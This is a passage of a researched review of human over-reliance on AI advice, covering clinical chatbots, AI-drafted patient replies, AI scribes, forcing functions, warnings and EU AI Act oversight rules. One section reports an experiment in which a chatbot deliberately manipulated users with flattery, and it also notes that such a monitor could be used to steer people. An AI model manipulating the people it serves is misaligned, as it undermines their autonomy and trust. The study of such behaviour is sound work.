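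Accepting a suggestion can save mental effort without saving time, and the shorter looks in the eye-tracking study suggest it sometimes does. But the authority of the advice probably also explains much of why people accept it. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This is close to the comparison missing from Shaw and Nave's experiments, and it supports the view that people defer to AI much as they defer to experts.

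The best example of a real time saving is a trial by Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. At two hospitals in western China, a chatbot interviewed patients for about three and a half minutes before they saw a specialist, then wrote a report that included possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Of the 2,069 patients in the trial, a third saw the specialist without using the chatbot.

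Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report, and their consultations then took 3.1 minutes, compared with 4.4 for patients who had not used the chatbot. Counting the reading time, they saved about a minute per patient. Doctors with such short appointments have a strong reason to accept a ready-made diagnosis.

Tao and colleagues checked the specialists' notes for signs that doctors were directly adopting the chatbot's content. They trained a classifier to tell from a note whether the patient had used the chatbot, and it did no better than chance. The number of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes didn't differ reliably between the two groups of patients either. The researchers call the classifier's failure "compelling evidence" that doctors were not doing this.

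The result is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial made copying difficult. Specialists read the report on the patient's phone so that they could not paste it into their notes. A doctor could still read a diagnosis there, accept it without much thought and type it in their usual style. If the doctor would have made the same diagnosis anyway, as would often be the case, the notes would look like those from an ordinary consultation. The classifier would probably also miss a doctor who accepted a rare mistake by the chatbot.

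A separate comparison of the chatbot's reports with the specialists' notes is less reassuring. The diagnosis in the notes matched the chatbot's in 66.7% of cases. The notes differed from the reports in only 3% to 6% of cases across medical history, diagnosis and tests, and in the remaining cases the specialists had written nothing to compare. So when specialists did write something, it matched the chatbot's report more than 90% of the time. This could mean the chatbot was usually right, the specialists usually deferred to it, or both.

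To study this in real patients, where planting errors would be unsafe, researchers could ask other specialists to examine some of the patients without seeing the chatbot's report. They could then check the treating doctors' notes to see how often the doctors had followed the chatbot when the specialists disagreed with it.

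## Drafted replies to patients and drafted medical notes

In most of the diagnosis experiments, doctors saved little or no time by accepting a suggestion. Drafted replies and notes, by contrast, are meant to leave doctors with less to write. Health-record systems log when someone opens a message, starts a reply and sends it, so researchers can measure the time saved in seconds, and so far it has been small.

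### How the record system drafts a reply

Many patients can write to their doctors through a hospital's online portal. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Dutch university hospital used AI to draft the answers. When a message arrived, a language model sorted it as a general question or one about test results, medicines or paperwork. GPT-4 then wrote a draft using instructions for that type of message, the patient's words, and details from the record, such as allergies and upcoming appointments.

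Clinicians saw the draft next to the message and chose whether to start with it or with a blank reply. They could edit the draft as much or as little as they liked, but they couldn't send it directly from the first screen.

Early American pilot programs used much the same feature, made by the record-software company Epic. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes the version at UC San Diego, where a draft usually appeared within a minute of the patient's message. By default, the software added a notice that the named doctor had reviewed and edited the text, so the notice is not evidence that the doctor had checked anything.

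Discarding a draft takes less effort than discarding a long block of suggested code. In the Dutch study, a typical reply written from scratch was 34 words long.

### The early pilots

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports on a five-week pilot at Stanford in summer 2023. When a draft was available, the 162 clinicians started with it 20% of the time on average. They took about 260 seconds per reply before the pilot and 268 during it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

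In San Diego the same summer, Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly chose which of 52 volunteer doctors would get drafts first, and also followed 70 doctors who had no drafts. Access to drafts increased the time doctors spent reading before they began a reply by 21.8%. Writing time did not change reliably, and replies became 17.9% longer. For the doctors who got drafts first, median reading time rose by only five seconds, from 26 to 31.

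A fluent draft may save little work because decisions about treatment still need a doctor's judgement. In one of the San Diego examples, a patient had mentioned that the pharmacy stocked a certain dose of a medicine, and the draft offered to prescribe it. The doctor kept the draft's friendly remarks about the holiday weekend and a trip to Thailand, but replaced the offer with a concern that the dose was fairly high.

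Drafts can also waste time on messages that nobody answers. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of 75 health professionals in New York, the system drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of messages got no response. Using a draft saved about 20 seconds per response, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But with four unanswered messages for every answered one, a clinician who spent five seconds looking at each unused draft would lose the whole 20 seconds.

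These results are typical. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the AI drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and did not consistently save time, though many felt less burdened.

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and current models may well write more useful drafts. But Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers who compared AI replies with real ones concluded that doctors may spend more time correcting a draft than writing the reply themselves.

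### Where the seconds went in the Dutch study

The Dutch study covered 919 replies by 100 clinicians between March and June 2024. The clinicians started from the AI draft in 58% of replies, a much higher share than in the American pilots. In 43% of those replies, or about a quarter of the total, they kept more than a tenth of the draft's text.

| | Blank reply | Draft, under a tenth kept | Draft, a tenth or more kept |
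|---|---|---|---|
| Number of replies | 390 | 302 | 227 |
| Seconds before starting | 34 | 54 | 53 |
| Seconds writing | 88 | 100 | 74 |
| Total seconds | 157 | 171 | 153 |
| Words sent | 34 | 37 | 54 |

Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft spent about 14 seconds less writing than those who started from a blank reply, but they took about 19 seconds longer to begin, presumably because they were reading the draft. The four-second difference in total time could easily be due to chance. The times are medians, so the two stages do not add up to the total.

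Replies written with AI drafts were longer and took the same time to write, which is a benefit if patients wanted the extra detail. But the comparison isn't a fair test of the tool, because clinicians chose when to use drafts and may have used them for easier messages.

Some clinicians in the middle column also probably kept more of the draft than the cutoff of one tenth suggests. On a second measure of overlap, replies in that column matched a median of 58% of the draft's words, compared with 16% for blank replies.

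Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues take the pattern of use and editing as a sign that clinicians used the drafts safely. But they measured how much the text changed, not whether the replies were right. In their example, a draft told a patient to wait three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending in a stool sample. The doctor changed this to four weeks and added some sympathy. Counting changed words does not distinguish the change in medical advice from the change in tone.

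### Less burden without less time

Among the 73 clinicians who completed surveys before and after the Stanford pilot, the average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and exhaustion scores fell too. Yet the average clinician in the pilot used fewer than nine drafts in five weeks, which seems too few to relieve so much strain. The pilot had no comparison group, fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys, and those who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond.

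A smaller real effect is still plausible. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that starting from a draft takes less mental effort than facing a blank reply, although they did not measure this. Their suggestion would fit the experiments in which people chose the less tiring of two tasks without being paid to. One San Diego doctor valued the drafts' empathic tone, which may be tiring to produce after answering many messages.

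The Stanford clinicians expected the tool to save time and afterwards still believed it had, though the logs showed no saving. Like the programmers in METR's first trial, they may have thought the work was faster because it took less effort.

### Errors in the drafts that clinicians keep

Low use and frequent editing don't necessarily mean that clinicians check drafts carefully, since a clinician can discard a draft without looking for errors. Some San Diego doctors complained that the drafts were too nice or recommended too many appointments, and both faults are obvious at a glance. Drafts that pass this first look seem right, so clinicians have the least reason to read them closely. Clinicians could therefore reject many drafts and still miss most of the errors in the rest.

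Editing a draft is weak evidence that a doctor checked it. A doctor who adds "get well soon" has edited the draft, but may have left a wrong dose in it. Clinicians rarely send drafts almost unedited. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by Afshar and colleagues in which clinicians used 17.5% of drafts, and only 2.6% with little or no editing. If both figures are shares of all drafts, clinicians made little or no change to about one in seven of the drafts they used.

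The Stanford, San Diego and Dutch researchers did not plant errors, so their pilots don't show how often clinicians catch them. Hu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Suppose 7% of all drafts are dangerous, and clinicians use 20% of drafts without noticing which are dangerous until they edit. For every 1,000 messages, they would base replies on 14 dangerous drafts. If they caught half of the errors while editing, they would send seven dangerous replies.

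Low use limits the harm in this example, even though the catch rate is poor. If clinicians used 60% of drafts and nothing else changed, they would send 21 dangerous replies. The developer would have to cut the share of dangerous drafts to about 2.3% to bring the number back to seven. Making drafts more pleasant to read could therefore do harm if it raised their use without making them more accurate.

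### Software that listens to the visit

An *AI scribe* records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the medical note, which the clinician then edits and signs. This saves the clinician more writing than a drafted short reply to a message does. Because the clinician was present for the conversation, they can check the draft against memory. That is easier right after the visit than at the end of the day, when they may confuse patients with similar complaints.

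Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at UCLA to one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX, or to their usual method. Over two months, Nabla reduced the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the usual method, while DAX made no reliable difference.

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors using the AI scribe Nabla cut their time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a drop of 41 seconds. Doctors without a scribe also became 18 seconds faster, so Nabla can account for only about 23 seconds of that drop.

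Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, but the average saving is calculated across all their notes. If all the time was saved in visits with Nabla, the saving was about 78 seconds for each of those visits. That is close to the 72.6 seconds per patient that *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports from an emergency department, although doctors there chose when to use the scribe.

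A trial in Wisconsin found a larger daily time saving. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, gave AI scribes to 66 clinicians in three waves, in random order. After the researchers removed a few extreme values, the clinicians spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day (95% confidence interval 15 to 26 minutes). They typically used the scribe for about 71% of their notes, which may explain much of the difference from the UCLA result. Work outside normal hours also appeared to fall, but that reduction was no longer reliable once the researchers removed extreme values.

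Studies without a comparison group can make digital scribes look much better than they are. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a study of 3,442 doctors in which the time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for everyone else, a difference of only about 12 seconds. A much smaller study in the same review had no comparison group and reported that 19 frequent users saved 1.8 minutes per visit.

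As with drafted replies, clinicians' relief seems greater than the time saved would explain. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* covers a comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the researchers, thought the modest time savings were unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout. In the Wisconsin trial, nearly all of the ten clinicians interviewed said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if they lost the software.

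### Mistakes in the notes

Some mistakes are easy to see. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch AI scribe that turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care". After another patient talked about their cancer treatment, the same scribe put advice to continue chemotherapy into a heart specialist's note. That advice looks normal in a medical note, so a doctor has to think about who gave it to notice the mistake.

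*Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites research on AI-written notes that found rates of about 1.5% for invented content and 3.5% for omissions across nearly 13,000 sentences. If each sentence has a 1.5% chance of containing something invented, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes will have at least one such sentence.

The UCLA doctors said they "occasionally" found clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions or wrong pronouns. Their answers can't include the errors they missed. Omissions are probably overrepresented among those, because a reviewer has to recognise that something is absent, as *For the record* points out. The same review cites evidence that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, a language model's mistakes usually read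 smoothly, whereas misheard words often make a sentence look odd.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, reviewers examined 50 AI-drafted discharge notes and found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six doctors who worked from the draft with the invention, five removed the false entry and the least experienced left it in. This fits the finding that inexperienced doctors accept more wrong diagnostic advice, but one error and six doctors are too few to estimate how often doctors catch such errors.

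The omissions were less worrying than they first appeared, because the six doctors left out the same item in 21 of the 36 notes they wrote by hand on the same cases. Some of what an auditor calls an omission may be a detail most doctors would not record.

### How much clinicians edit

When clinicians edit AI-drafted notes, they mostly change the medical content. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 passages that clinicians had changed in 200 notes. About 40% of the changes involved tests, procedures or other orders, and 27% involved medicines, such as correcting "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. Only 7% concerned tone or how certain the note sounded. At least some clinicians were clearly reading for content, but the study included only edited notes, so it can't show how many notes clinicians sign unchanged.

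Clinicians seem to add text more readily than they remove it. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, which covered 248 notes, doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. They may have filled in what they remembered without looking for false statements, or there may usually have been nothing to delete. If the 1.5% rate of invented content applied to these short notes, even a perfect reviewer would find nothing invented in most of them.

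Clinicians may edit less as they get used to a scribe, but these studies don't follow the same clinicians' edits for long enough to tell. In the San Diego pilot of drafted replies, median reading time was 31 seconds in both weeks one to three and weeks four to six. Replies became shorter again, falling from 304 characters to 276, so doctors don't seem to have been accepting more of the drafts over time. However, six weeks may be too short for a habit to form, and reading time includes the time spent on the patient's message.

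Clinicians could be editing less because the drafts have improved, rather than because they are taking less care. Afshar and Baumann warn that the company behind a scribe can update it without notice, so the software may work differently in week 15 than in week 2. An update could also make the software worse. A clinician who checked carefully for the first month and then relaxed would be relying on evidence about an older version.

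### Time saved and errors missed

None of these studies tests whether the clinicians who save the most time also miss the most errors. The Wisconsin team measured time and note quality separately. The notes scored high on average, with 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, but an AI judge appears to have assigned the scores, and a set of notes with a high average can still include a few dangerous ones.

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) asked staff at a Romanian hospital how much time AI saved them and how much of its output they checked. The 56 who regularly used tools such as ChatGPT for medical documents estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day. They said they checked 70% of the output line by line, and 64% had seen at least one error that could have affected a patient. The researchers did not report whether those who saved more time checked less, and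 nobody compared the documents with what had happened to the patients.

Staff who trusted the tools more said they checked less (a correlation of −0.31), but Pyae found no such link among chatbot users. Staff who had encountered a serious error reported checking 74% of the output, and the others 64%. Seeing an error may make people more careful, but people who check more will also find more errors.

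Checking AI drafts can take up the time they save. The scribe at UCLA saved an average of about 23 seconds per note, so an extra half-minute of checking on every note would have cancelled the saving. In simulated visits reviewed in *For the record*, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, longer than the UCLA doctors spent on a whole note. The visits and software differed, so this doesn't show that the UCLA doctors checked too little.

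## Designs that make the user stop and think

Careful checking can use up the time a tool saves, so users often skip it unless something makes them do it. A forcing function builds the check into the interface. The idea comes partly from medicine, where a checklist or a planned pause makes a doctor reconsider a diagnosis before acting on it.

### Holding back the suggestion

Much of the later research builds on an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar its flavour was. The AI was right on 75% of the meals. On the rest, it suggested removing the wrong ingredient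 because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing functions withheld both at first. One showed them only to people who clicked a button, and another showed them only after people had given their own answer, which they could then change. The third made people wait 30 seconds, with a message that the AI was processing the image. The results cover 199 online workers, who each judged two sets of 12 meals, with a different design for each set.

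The table shows how people chose the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

| | Chose correctly | Followed the AI | Made another mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 51% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Suggestion held back | 27% | 48% | 26% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but they still followed almost half of the wrong suggestions. They also chose correctly much less often than people who had no AI. The three forcing functions did not differ reliably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a button that takes one click.

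Across all the meals, whether the AI was right or wrong, people chose the correct ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it probably lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67% by rough arithmetic. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise describes forcing in this experiment as also reducing reliance on correct suggestions.

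If these figures held for other tools, forcing would raise accuracy only when the tool was wrong more than about 21% of the time. With a tool that was wrong 5% of the time, every hundred suggestions would bring about one more right answer where the tool was wrong and nearly five fewer where it was right. The five-point loss is an uncertain estimate, and a missed error may do far more harm than a needless change. Still, a design that improves decisions in an experiment where the tool is often wrong could make them worse with a more accurate tool.

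### Who gained and who minded

Buçinca and colleagues write in their abstract that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. But on a five-point scale, participants' wish to use the system averaged 3.62 with the forcing designs and 3.78 without them, and their trust averaged 3.72 and 3.91. Neither difference was reliable, though people found the forcing designs more complex.

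The evidence that effective designs annoy people is mainly correlational. People who liked and trusted a system more made fewer correct choices when it was wrong. This could be because effective designs annoy people, or because people who trust a system tend to follow it, whatever the design.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by their *need for cognition*, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. In the half who enjoyed it more, forcing cut the rate of following wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. In the other half, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that forcing is more beneficial to people who enjoy effortful thinking, and could therefore widen the gap between the two groups. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* repeats this conclusion.

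There is only thin evidence that forcing people to think helps those who enjoy thinking more than it helps others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct ingredients by 21 percentage points among people who enjoyed thinking and by 17 among the others, and both gains were reliable. The groups differed clearly only when the replacement also had to be right. Without forcing, people who enjoyed thinking followed wrong suggestions more often than the others did, perhaps partly because the others made more mistakes of their own. Shaw and Nave, by contrast, found more surrender to AI among people who enjoy thinking less.

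### Questions, cues and obstacles

Later results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, reports that several interventions had a neutral or negative effect.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing questions on longer work. The 214 participants reviewed AI drafts, such as news summaries or meeting minutes, along with the plan the AI had followed. Three of the five plans had a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan before giving their verdict. A second had to pick the plan's most critical step and consider what would happen if that step changed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

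Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But the only reliable difference was between those questions and the "what if" questions, where over-reliance was highest. Neither type reliably reduced over-reliance compared with having no questions. Under-reliance did not differ reliably between groups, though it was highest in the group without questions, so there was no sign in this study that the questions made people reject good work.

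Their regression, as published, shows that the questions about assumptions roughly halved the odds of an accurate verdict, and that people judged flawed plans more accurately than sound ones. The raw figures show the opposite on both points, so the regression may have modelled the odds of a mistaken verdict, not an accurate one. If so, it would favour the questions about assumptions over no questions.

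Participants rated the combination of both sets of questions as the most helpful, but it did not reliably reduce over-reliance.

Showing people a cue while a chatbot is manipulating them may protect them more than also requiring a written response. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery, to influence their choices. People without protection followed 71.7% of the recommendations it pushed. When a separate monitor displayed a cue as the manipulation happened, they followed 53.7%. A version that also made people write a response did not reliably reduce compliance, but with only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

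The people who resisted did not report more awareness of manipulation. The researchers consider this a danger because whoever controls such a monitor could also use it to steer people.

The benefit of answering first seems to depend on having enough time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with plenty of time tended to write better essays if they worked alone before using a language model, while people who were short of time did better using the model from the start. But Swaroop's hurried participants over-relied on AI less when they answered first. Both findings can be true because someone who answers first in a hurry may resist wrong advice and still produce worse work.

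Showing advice only on request does little to stop people who want it. In the experiment by Sabouri and colleagues, people who had already given their own answer still asked for advice on 77% of the claims.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write short texts with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys at opposite ends of the keyboard, and another answered only with questions. All six increased workload and task time, and made people feel that the text was more their own. Effects on memory varied, and the study did not measure whether people caught errors. Friction helped when it kept people working on the text, but got in the way when they had to put their effort into managing the interface.

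### Warnings about error

A warning takes less effort from the user than a forcing function because the user can carry on without doing anything. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments with an invented medical task. Participants decided whether tissue samples showed a disease based on whether most of the cells were dark or light. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60 samples, always those with one particular mix of dark and light cells. Participants then classified more samples without the AI.

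The first experiment, with 175 students, compared two ways of describing the same AI. One group learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third received neither figure. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 participants, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The last experiment also included people who never had AI help.

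These are the error rates on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong:

| Experiment | What people were told | With AI | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Neither figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
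| 3 | General warning, but never had AI | 4% | 6% |

In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the only reliable difference was between people told that 20% of the advice was wrong and people given no error or accuracy figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the samples with AI help. The warning did not seem to make people reject correct advice. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy. The results lean that way, but the difference between the error and accuracy groups could easily be due to chance.

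The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment, but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. Warned participants followed about a third of the AI's wrong recommendations, although people working alone almost never made the same mistakes. The AI helped with some other samples, but across all 60, by a rough calculation, people with AI were wrong about 6% of the time, with or without the warning, and people without AI were wrong about 3% of the time.

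Ignorance of the AI's errors doesn't explain this. In the third experiment, 85% of the warned participants and 81% of the others said they had noticed errors. Those who had put the error rate at around 20% on average, slightly above the true 17%. In the first experiment, the group without any figures made the most accurate estimate but still followed more wrong advice than any other group.

In the inequality for when a check is worthwhile, a general warning can change only the user's estimate of *p*, and these users already had a good estimate. They would have gained more from learning that the AI failed on samples where the two colours were nearly balanced, because they would have known which samples to check.

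Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reach a similar view in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on chatbots. General warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to adopt, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. More promisingly, Cabrera and colleagues found that, in three kinds of task, people detected more errors when they had a description of where the AI tended to fail.

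### Prompts that people stop noticing

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something repeated. The best evidence comes from computer security, where people see the same warning so often that they dismiss it without reading it. In 2018, Anthony Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people's responses to security warnings over a five-day working week. People paid less attention as the warnings repeated, and their attention recovered only partly between days. In a three-week field experiment, people also became less likely to heed warnings about the permissions phone apps requested. Changing how the warnings looked slowed the decline.

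*Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse. It also mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. A similar process may explain why Claude Code users blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session than early on, though other explanations are possible.

Most experiments on forcing functions have been too short to show whether the effects last. Buçinca's participants used each design for 12 scored meals, and Ghosh's reviewed five drafts. Over months of handling 200 suggestions a day, people who have to answer first may learn to enter anything that makes the AI's answer appear, and those who have to wait 30 seconds may learn to look at their phones during the wait.

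Chen and Gero ran into this kind of evasion while building their chatbots. One required a prompt of at least 20 words, but they found it was easy to reach the minimum by repeating a sentence, so they had to add a check that rejected such prompts. A required written answer can therefore show that someone typed something, but designers have to look at the person's decisions to learn whether they thought about it.

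### What ten seconds costs

A delay that seems trivial in an experiment adds up at work. If a tool makes 200 suggestions a day and a new design delays each one by ten seconds, the user waits about 33 minutes a day. A tool that had been saving eight seconds per suggestion would now slow the user down. The programmers in Mozannar's study saw about 49 suggestions in 12 minutes, so a ten-second delay on each would have taken up about eight of those minutes.

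The delay may prevent few errors for the time it takes. If 2% of the 200 suggestions are wrong, the user sees four errors a day. If the delay reduces the share of errors that the user follows by 16 percentage points, as forcing did in Buçinca's experiment, the user avoids about 0.64 more errors a day and spends 52 minutes waiting for each one avoided. That wait is worthwhile if the error would harm a patient, but not if it would leave a clumsy phrase in an email.

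A delay is less of a burden if people can do something else while they wait, but then it no longer makes them think about the suggestion. Chen and Gero considered making users wait a long time for each reply but dropped the idea because the waits seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and felt punitive.

Asking users to answer before they see the AI's suggestion takes more of their time when the answer is long. A doctor can write down a suspected diagnosis in a few seconds, but a programmer who has to write a function before seeing the suggested one has little left to gain from the suggestion. This design therefore best suits work in which the judgement is difficult but the answer is short.

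People can also avoid designs that make them stop and think. Many Claude Code users turned off its approval prompts. A company that adds such prompts may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if its own customers make fewer mistakes.

### Adding friction only to risky cases

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using strong forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Suppose a system could pick out 20 of the 200 suggestions, and those 20 contained three of the four errors. Delaying only those 20 would take a little over three minutes a day. With the same 16-point improvement, the user would avoid about one more error every two days, with about seven minutes of delay per error avoided instead of 52.

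The time saved depends entirely on how well the system picks suggestions for the user to check. If it chose 20 at random, they would contain 0.4 errors on average, and avoiding each error would again take 52 minutes. The system could use a language model's own confidence to choose, but this signal is least useful for the errors that matter most, those the model makes with high confidence. Developers would need records of which suggestions turned out to be wrong, and users don't produce such records when they accept errors without noticing.

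A program can often identify a high-stakes suggestion more easily than a wrong one. It can recognise a command that deletes files or a sentence that changes a drug dose without knowing whether either is wrong. A designer could require the user to check these suggestions deliberately and let ordinary ones through. But someone has to list the serious mistakes beforehand, and harmful errors that aren't on the list would get no extra scrutiny.

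Selective friction could also make people less careful with the suggestions it doesn't interrupt. If the system usually interrupts before a mistake, users may assume that a suggestion is safe when no interruption comes. The students in Skitka's flight simulator made this kind of omission error when their aid failed to announce an event. A trial would therefore need to measure how often users catch mistakes in the suggestions the system lets through as well as in those it stops.

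Buçinca and colleagues also propose stricter designs for people who are less inclined to think hard. In their experiment, those people didn't like or trust the forcing designs any less than the ordinary ones. But tailoring the designs would require the system to collect information about how each user thinks. *AI Watchdog* warns that a system that learned who trusts AI most would also reveal who is easiest to manipulate, and recommends running such monitors on the user's own device.

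### The EU's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

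The experiments on warnings suggest that knowing AI can be wrong is not enough to stop people from following bad advice. Vicente and Matute's participants knew roughly how often the AI was wrong, yet many still followed it and made mistakes that people working alone rarely made. The Pakistani doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI and still did worse when its advice was flawed. In Skitka's experiment, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference. None of these studies tested professional overseers with a legal duty. They may take more care, but people who do the job every day are also more likely to become habituated.

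Article 14 requires more than awareness. Overseers must also be able to interpret the AI's output and override it. These abilities equip them to catch errors, but they may not use them, and everyone in the warning experiments was free to reject the AI's advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* points out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need. A company could easily treat a training slide and a line of text on the screen as sufficient.

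The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. In general, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This rule requires a check rather than a state of mind, but both people could still defer to the system's suggested match.

Regulators could instead ask for evidence that oversight works. An employer could plant errors in a sample of cases, remove them before they did harm, and report the overseers' catch rate and false rejection rate. Pay combined with immediate feedback more than doubled the catch rate in Shaw and Nave's experiment, and planted errors would let an employer give such feedback at work. The sample would have to be small, because frequent planted errors would make overseers more alert than they normally are.

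Courts already look beyond disclosure in some cases. Blanchard and colleagues describe a tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for false information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Courts have also penalised lawyers for failing to verify AI-generated filings that contained invented citations. Unlike a warning, such rulings raise *L* for the people and companies who could have checked, because they bear more of the loss.

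## Designs that make checking cheaper

Designers can also make checking easier rather than slow down acceptance. In the inequality for when a check is worthwhile, this lowers *c*, the time and effort a check takes, or raises *d*, the chance that it finds the error. The check in the earlier example was not worth a minute of the user's time, but it would be worth ten seconds.

### Mazes with the route drawn in

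The best-known evidence comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, for which Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five maze studies with 731 online workers. Participants had to find the true exit among four possible ones, and a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could find the mistake.

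The drawn route made no reliable difference in small mazes (10 squares by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25). In the largest mazes (50 by 50), it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions and made them more accurate. The route saves little work in a small maze, which is quick to solve, but in a large one tracing a line is far easier than searching for the way out.

The form of the explanation also mattered. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not reliably reduce over-reliance compared with no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited these 15 separately and compared them with participants from the earlier studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

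People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, participants could give up some of their pay for an explanation, and they gave up more for the drawn route than for the written one.

These results fit the view that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because the route contained everything needed to judge the answer and every wrong answer had a visible fault. By contrast, when a language model misreads a document, it can give an explanation with no visible fault.

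### Explanations that don't help people check

Many earlier experiments found that explanations made people accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that those explanations did too little to make checking easier. For example, following an AI's reasoning about a reading-comprehension question can take as much effort as reading the passage.

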